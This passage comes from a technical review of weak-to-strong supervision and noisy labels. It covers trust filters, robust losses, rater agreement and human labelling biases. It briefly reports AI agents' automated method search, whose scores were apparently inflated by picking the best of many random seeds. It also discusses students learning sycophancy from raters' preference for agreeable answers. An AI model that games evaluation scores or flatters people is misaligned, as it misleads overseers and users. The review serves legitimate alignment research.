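| General knowledge | 12–91% | 18–94% | 93–114% | 1–5–2 |
| Mathematics | 73–85% | 79–88% | 89–93% | 0–2–2 |
| Chess | 70–96% | 75–102% | 76–110% | 4–1–3 |

The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student had gained less than a point from random weak labels. With filtered labels it reached 80.9 per cent, 0.3 points below its accuracy with correct labels. In a separate mathematics test, a small Gemma model supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose initial accuracy was 45.8 per cent. Random weak labels lowered the student's accuracy to 43.0 per cent, and the supervisor's most confident labels lowered it to 41.3. Labels selected by the trust filter raised it to 51.1, close to the 51.7 it reached with correct labels.

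Filtering by the supervisor's confidence is simpler than using the trust filter and sometimes works nearly as well. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues showed the supervisor five worked examples before measuring its confidence, recovery for the Qwen students on general knowledge was 86 to 99 per cent, compared with 93 to 104 per cent for the trust filter.

The general-knowledge results may be too optimistic. The filter's AUC was at least 0.996 on the ARC and OpenBookQA datasets but only 0.69 to 0.85 on the other two, SciQ and Social IQa. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to the size of the MMLU training data, about 100,000 questions. Overlap between the training and test questions could also explain it, because the large training file distributed with MMLU draws on older datasets that include ARC and OpenBookQA. If they used that file, the filter may have learned whether the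 supervisor was right on some of the questions it later scored. This concern does not apply to the chess puzzles, which came from separate subsets.

Outside chess, the researchers also used the target task's true labels to decide how many weak labels to keep. They propose a more practical rule that needs a small sample of correct target labels. Suppose the aim is 95 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of the retained labels are wrong. If 200 labels in the sample pass the threshold, the rule allows 8.7 percentage points for chance, so at most two of the 200 may be wrong. In their test, a rule of this kind kept 16 per cent of the weak labels.

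Recovery can exceed 100 per cent because the filter changes which examples the student sees, whereas the baseline uses correct labels on randomly chosen examples. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the selection, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered chess puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions. The largest student then solved 43.6 per cent of test puzzles, compared with 44.1 per cent before the replacement and 39.9 per cent when trained on official solutions to random puzzles. Most of the advantage over correct labels on random puzzles therefore came from the choice of puzzles. A chess engine also rated many of the supervisor's supposedly wrong moves as stronger than the official ones.

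### Chaining the filter

OpenAI's bootstrapping passed labels through a chain of increasingly capable models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a similar chain on chess with a trust filter at every step. Their chain began with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 6.9 per cent of puzzles and ended with a 14-billion-parameter one.

| How the 14-billion-parameter model was trained | Puzzles solved |
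|---|---|
| Directly by the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| Correct labels on random puzzles | 40.0% |
| Directly by the smallest model, with filter | 44.1% |
| Directly by the 8-billion-parameter model, with filter | 46.1% |
| Chain, with filter | 48.2% |

The chain added one point without the filter and four points with it. However, each trust function works on only one supervisor's hidden states, so every new supervisor needs its own function and correct labels to train it. The chess database has plenty of correct labels, but a chain meant to continue beyond human ability would run out of them where they were most needed. A human supervisor at the start of the chain would have no hidden states to record, so the filter would need other evidence of when that person is wrong.

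### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

A trust function scores a label by whether it is correct. Li and Cai argue that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value, because a student does not inherit all of its supervisor's errors. They study students whose predictions are linear in the training labels, and they measure squared error. The simplest such student reproduces the part of the labels that it can represent and drops the rest. Its error is therefore the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

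In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6. These figures would arise if the supervisor's error had components of size 4 and 1, the student could represent only one of them, and the student's error with correct labels were 2.

Unlabelled data cannot always show which supervisor is better. Suppose that each question has three features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 at random, and that the student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. If the true answer is ½u + v, supervisor 1 has a mean squared error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, while supervisor 2 has an error of 11.25 and its student 8.25. If the true answer is −½u − v, the errors are swapped between the two supervisors and between their students. The questions, weak labels and trained students are the same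 in both cases, but the better supervisor is different.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors and n correct labels of +1 or −1, Li and Cai bound the expected extra error from imperfect weights at (m − 1)/n, however large the student's representation. For five supervisors and 100 labels, this is 0.04. Error on rare cases can still be high when the average is low, and 100 random questions have a 37 per cent chance of including none from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, and all the experiments use synthetic data.

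### Losses that cancel uniform noise

A robust loss keeps every label and tries to limit the damage from wrong ones. Most theory about such losses concerns a symmetry condition: for any prediction, the losses over all possible labels must sum to a constant. Suppose there are C classes and, with probability p, a random label replaces the given one. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* shows that the expected loss becomes

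(1 − p) × (loss on clean labels) + (p/C) × (average sum of losses over all labels).

If the sum of the losses over all possible labels is constant, the noise only rescales and shifts the loss, so the best classifier stays the same. This holds as long as the correct label is still the most common, which requires a noise rate below 50 per cent for two classes and below 90 per cent for ten. When the noise rate depends on the true class, *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) adds the condition that the best classifier has zero loss on clean labels.

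The unhinged loss meets the symmetry condition for two classes. For neural networks, the standard example of a symmetric loss is the mean absolute error, 1 − q, where q is the probability the student gives to the training label. Its sum over all C labels is always C − 1. Cross-entropy, −ln q, does not meet the condition, because with two classes its sum is 1.4 when the student is undecided and 4.6 when the student is 99 per cent confident.

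The mean absolute error also weakens the influence of correct labels early in training. The gradient on the labelled class's score has magnitude 1 − q under cross-entropy and q(1 − q) under the mean absolute error, where q is the probability the student gives the label. A label with a probability of 1 per cent therefore has a hundredth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. This resembles BrownBoost's treatment of hopeless examples, except that it applies from the start of training. An untrained student with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 1 per cent, so even correct labels hardly influence it.

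*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) attributes the slow convergence of symmetric losses to the strictness of the symmetry condition, and lists several compromises. One is generalized cross-entropy, which multiplies a label's influence on training by the model's predicted probability for that label, raised to a power q between 0 and 1. With q = 0.5, a label to which the model assigns a probability of 1 per cent has a tenth of the influence it would have under ordinary cross-entropy.

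*Symmetrization of Loss Functions* instead makes any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all labels. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives a multi-class unhinged loss. This loss is linear in the scores, so a label's influence doesn't fade when the student contradicts it. A variant called α-MAE mixes this loss with the mean absolute error. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes.

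| Loss | Clean labels | 40% uniform noise | 80% uniform noise | 40% class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 | 45.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Unhinged | 74.7 | 59.9 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 42.0 |

The new losses solve most of the learning problem and do much better than cross-entropy under uniform noise, but they do slightly worse in the last column. That result depends heavily on the training schedule. When the learning rate stayed constant until near the end of training, α-MAE reached 65.0 per cent and cross-entropy 49.1.

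Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, use a looser condition, requiring only that the best prediction for a mixture of labels is the most common label. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent uniform noise, a combination of two earlier robust losses beat cross-entropy by 28 percentage points, but with the same amount of class-dependent noise it won by only 4.5 points. They also found that accuracy under two robust losses rose quickly, then stalled or fell as the network began to fit the wrong labels.

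### Robust losses in weak-to-strong training

Xu and colleagues have tested robust losses on weak-to-strong tasks, including reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the student's prediction and the weak label. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent, cross-entropy is lowest when the student also gives it 60 per cent, whereas reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student gives it 100 per cent. Reverse cross-entropy satisfies the symmetry condition for two classes. A label's influence is proportional to the supervisor's log-odds, so a 99 per cent label has about 11 times as much influence as a 60 per cent one. Labels near 50 per cent therefore do little harm, but the supervisor's confident mistakes have the most influence.

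Reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary training for all six pairs of models on one preference dataset, HH-RLHF, but for only one of six on another, CAI-Harmless. OpenAI's confidence loss beat ordinary training equally often on each dataset, perhaps because both losses push the student towards certainty. Xu and colleagues got more consistent results by using reverse cross-entropy only on the labels the supervisor was least sure of. This method beat ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, although the median gain was only about a quarter of a percentage point and the largest was 3.2 points.

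*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* also reports that reverse losses did better in most settings. It argues for these losses on the grounds that a weak supervisor's top answer is more reliable than the probabilities it assigns to the others. This argument is weaker when there are only two possible answers.

The symmetry theorem cannot explain these gains, because a weak supervisor's errors are not uniform. If those errors follow a rule that the student can represent, a student that confidently copies the supervisor has a mean absolute error of zero on the weak labels. Imitation then minimizes a symmetric loss just as it minimizes cross-entropy.

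### What Claude's search found

Most of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe from their automated search also decide how far to believe each label. The search, which raised PGR on chat preferences from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97, cost about $18,000. Five of the methods that the Claude agents found were:

| Method | Treatment of the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | Nearly ignores labels that contradict a pattern in the student's hidden states | 0.93 |
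| Posterior labels | Combines each label with the student's own view, according to the supervisor's estimated reliability | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half that best fit the student's representation | 0.75 |
| Confident-first curriculum | Starts with the supervisor's more confident half, then uses all labels | 0.68 |
| Learnability smoothing | Weakens labels on which the student's loss falls little during training | 0.62 |

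The first method searches the student's hidden states for a direction along which swapping the order of two responses reverses the verdict. This search uses no labels, and the weak labels only determine which end of the direction means "better". The method then trains mainly on examples where the weak label and the direction agree, whereas AdaBoost gives more weight to examples where the label and the current ensemble disagree.

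The curriculum is instructive because the human researchers had also tried training on the supervisor's high-confidence labels, with much less success. The agents' curriculum adds the low-confidence labels back in a second phase, at half the learning rate. Unlimited scoring probably inflated the PGRs in the table, since it also let agents pick the best of many random seeds.

The researchers tried two methods on both mathematics and code. One failed on code because it relied on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there. Similarly, the posterior-label method hardly helped Claude Sonnet 4 because the model's untrained preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, since they tried only a single-token choice between two responses.

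### Hard examples and confident mistakes

Filters tend to discard hard examples first, because supervisors make more mistakes on them. In chess, the trust filter tended to keep puzzles with lower difficulty ratings. To test whether this explained the filter's success, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set and trained students on the supervisor's unfiltered labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 24.8 per cent of test puzzles, up from 22.1 with an ordinary random sample and close to the 25.4 it reached with the filter. The 14-billion-parameter student fell from 38.1 to 35.9 per cent with the easier mix, but reached 44.1 with the filter.

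The filter helped large students even though it was biased toward easy puzzles. But these results are averages over all test puzzles, and in OpenAI's chess experiment, training on easy puzzles raised the average without improving performance on hard ones. The same could be true here, which would matter because hard cases are why we want a student stronger than its supervisor.

A further weakness of confidence-based filters is that they keep the mistakes the supervisor is confident of. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Half of these mistakes are scattered, and the supervisor is unsure of them, while the other half follow a pattern, and it is confident of them. It is also unsure of 200 of its correct labels. Dropping all 300 unsure labels cuts the share of wrong labels from 20 to 14 per cent, but raises the share of patterned mistakes from 10 to 14 per cent. The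 only mistakes the filter removed are the scattered ones, which a student with enough data could have averaged out.

Some methods from Claude's search share this problem even though they do not rely on the supervisor's confidence. Overlap density favours labels that a simple classifier can predict from the student's representation and that match the labels of similar examples. If a supervisor approves every answer that includes a citation, its wrong labels on answers with invented sources may pass both tests.

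A trust function can catch the supervisor's confident mistakes because it learns from correct labels which confident answers are wrong. It can catch only the kinds of mistake that the source labels expose. If the people who labelled the source task never checked whether the cited references existed, the trust function would learn to accept answers that cite invented ones.

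## How human labelling errors differ from random noise

A student trained directly on human labels can repeat its labellers' oversights, just as a trust function can. To find the pattern in such errors, researchers need data with both ordinary people's labels and the correct labels.

### CIFAR-10 relabelled by people

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image sets that each contain 50,000 tiny training photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. For CIFAR-10, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, independently labelled each image. Their base pay was three cents per ten images. The researchers did not use the known labels to reject anyone's work.

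Individual workers mislabelled 17 to 18 per cent of the images, and a majority vote of the three was wrong on 9.0 per cent. The researchers also made a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, and 40.2 per cent of its labels are wrong. For CIFAR-100, each image was labelled by only one worker, and 40.2 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Workers mostly confused classes that look alike. They mistook trucks and cars for each other far more often than any other pair, and they were more likely to call a deer a horse than the reverse. Random flips could reproduce this pattern if the flip rates differed by class but every truck had the same chance of being labelled "car". To test whether the chance of a mistake also depends on the individual picture, Wei and colleagues used a trained network to sort the images of each class into five clusters of similar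 pictures. They then compared the human errors in each cluster with random flips that had the same overall confusion rates for each class. The human errors varied between clusters far more than the random flips did (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

That p-value shows that the picture affects labelling errors, but not how much. The accuracy of networks trained on each kind of label is a better guide to the size of the effect. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The random flips again match the human labels' confusion rates. DivideMix first picks out the labels that are probably correct.

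| Training labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training, random flips | Ordinary training, human errors | DivideMix, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9.0% | 92.1 | 87.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 91.0 | 85.0 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40.2% | 86.7 | 77.7 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 56.7 | 55.5 | 71.1 |

With correct labels, ordinary training reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Randomly flipping 9 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the same number of human errors lowered it by five, almost as much as randomly flipping 40 per cent. The networks also memorised wrong human labels more readily than random ones.

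The gap is not the same everywhere. It is only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, perhaps because confusion rates among 100 classes already capture most of the pattern. DivideMix did about equally well with both kinds of error, and another method, ELR, did slightly better with human errors on CIFAR-10. (DivideMix has other advantages over ordinary training, including a second network, so the last column does not isolate the effect of its filtering.)

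Some of the "errors" are also debatable. If a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish and the official label is "flatfish", a worker who answers "man" counts as wrong.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose three people are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

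If three people each label 80 per cent of cases correctly but all mislabel the same cases, their majority vote is also right 80 per cent of the time, so the second and third person do not improve accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 workers' errors were much closer to independent. If they had been fully independent, at least two of the three workers would have been wrong on 8.3 per cent of images, so the majority vote could have been wrong on at most that many. The vote's actual error was 9.0 per cent, so the workers' errors overlapped slightly more than chance would produce. All three gave the same wrong label on only about 0.5 per cent of images, since they agreed on 60.27 per cent and were all correct on 59.79 per cent.

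Adding voters does not always make a committee more accurate. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the probability that a shared influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose voters are right 85 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of questions but only 35 per cent of the time on the other tenth, which are misleading, for an average of 80 per cent. A majority of three is right on 87 per cent of all questions, and a majority of eleven on 91 per cent. As the committee grows further, accuracy falls back towards 90 per cent because the majority gets almost every misleading question wrong.

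For each of three CIFAR-100 classes (pine trees, shrews and streetcars), workers chose one particular wrong label more often than the correct one. If other workers make the same mistakes, a vote among more workers would make the labels for these classes worse.

Labelling errors can survive averaging even when raters don't influence one another. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider how stressful working conditions might affect people who rate chatbot answers. If stress changes judgments in different directions, the changes average out, but if it persistently favours one kind of answer, averaging doesn't remove the bias. They propose ways to test for such a bias but have no data showing that it exists.

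### Consistency and agreement among raters of AI answers

Unlike the labels in CIFAR-10, the human judgments that companies use to train language models usually can't be checked against an answer key. Researchers can still test whether people give the same judgment when asked again and whether they agree with one another.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If people have stable preferences but choose against them with probability e, independently on each occasion, the two choices agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 68 per cent then implies an e of 20 per cent, the same error rate as in the voting example.

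Agreement was 74 per cent for pairs where the person first expressed a strong preference and 59 per cent where the preference was slight. The same formula gives error rates of about 15 and 29 per cent. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Massart noise, since labels flip more often on close calls but still less than half the time.

In *TaP* (2025), agreement between different raters approached 80 per cent on 300 pairs of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters. On 24 per cent of the pairs, raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

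Published agreement figures can be much higher than this because dataset makers select which ratings to keep. Agreement is often measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reached a kappa of 0.843 after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropping pairs on which these still differed widely. Dropping ties as well raised it to 0.878. The larger *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has a kappa of 0.890. Such selection removes visible disagreement but leaves any mistakes the raters share.

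Inconsistent raters may also change the average verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human feedback. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is directional. That is plausible, but random answers on a bounded scale would also pull averages towards the middle, and some of the raters removed may have held different views from those who remained.

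Consistency is also a limited test because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable ratings of informativeness instead of helpfulness.

### Preferences for length, confidence and agreement

The largest recent study of what raters reward is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. Participants first said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness. Their ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and the language of refusals as with the textual features the researchers chose to represent those qualities.

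A preference for longer answers is not necessarily an error, since a longer answer can be more useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that people tend to choose the longer of two answers, but it also cites work in which two methods of correcting for length made a model worse at predicting human preferences overall. On prompts where length mattered, the model's failure rate more than doubled. The preference also varies between people. In PRISM, those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

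The evidence on confidence comes closer to measuring an error. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

How much people appear to prefer AI that agrees with them depends on how researchers ask. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. When people compared written answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

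The effect is weak in training data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so the data do not show that raters reward flattery everywhere.

Even a modest bias can affect what a student learns. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, a student matches their labels most often by choosing the longer one every time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly argues that a model may learn sycophancy because a simple but undesirable rule can explain many labels at once.

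### Experiments with human supervisors

No published experiment appears to have repeated OpenAI's full procedure with people in place of the small supervisor and measured the PGR, though two studies come close.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) chose a task that language models do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Human annotators were right on 60 per cent of the test pairs, and a Llama 3 model given correct labels was right on 80 per cent. When the researchers instead prompted the model with 48 human-labelled pairs, it scored below 80 per cent.

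We can learn little from this about the pattern of human errors, because only 53.8 per cent of those 48 labels were correct. Even if the errors were random, the basic bound on sample size would be about 170 times as large as with correct labels, so by that measure 48 such labels are less useful than one correct label.

In a second task, which used more labels, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labelled by one crowdworker. In testing, it matched the majority verdict of four people 65.5 per cent of the time. The same model reached 68.0 per cent when trained on labels it had produced without human help. To produce them, the researchers searched for a consistent set in which the model could predict each label from the others. People also supplied the test verdicts, so a bias that most raters share would count as correct.

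The model's own labels also worked better than correct labels that the researchers had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that random errors do less harm than errors the student can imitate. A possible explanation is that the model's own errors fell mostly on questions it would have got wrong anyway, so learning them did little harm. A human supervisor's errors could also fall on questions the student would otherwise get right.

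Human labels are still necessary when only people know what they want. In another test, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not guess this arbitrary preference, and it did no better than chance using its own labels.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest case of a student outperforming its human teachers. They trained small networks from scratch to predict the next move in chess games between people, limiting each training set to players below a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, but only if they nearly always chose their most probable move. A network that picks each move as often as its teachers did also repeats their blunders at the same rate.

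Choosing the most probable move acts as a majority vote over all the players in the training data, which removes blunders that only a few of them would make in a given position. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found that those players' moves were less varied. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. These networks had no pretraining, so the study shows only how far a student can get by averaging out human errors.

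### Which noise model fits which error

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into item difficulty, annotators' stable habits and momentary lapses. The study found evidence of all three in a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The match between these sources of error and the noise models in the table below is an inference.

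| Human error | Closest noise model | Effect of a larger vote |
|---|---|---|
| Slips, such as pressing the wrong key | Random | Removes it |
| Close calls and unclear items that most people still get right | Massart | Removes it, but slowly where opinion is nearly even |
| One rater's stable habit | Agnostic if that rater labels everything; Massart if a large pool shares the work and most raters are right on each item | Removes it if the other raters lack the habit |
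| Items that mislead most people | Agnostic | Makes it worse |
| A shared preference for long, confident or agreeable answers | Agnostic wherever it misleads most raters | Makes it worse on those items |

Human labels fit the Massart model better than labels from a supervisor model that always gives the same answer. If each question goes to a randomly chosen person, the chance of a wrong label is the share of people who would get it wrong, which is often below one half. Human labels lose this advantage if one person labels everything, because that person's habits recur throughout the data.

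Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired, or who struggle to evaluate an answer, may fall back on the rule that longer is better. If so, their errors would become more systematic on harder questions, where people most need a student stronger than themselves. The student could also easily imitate this rule.
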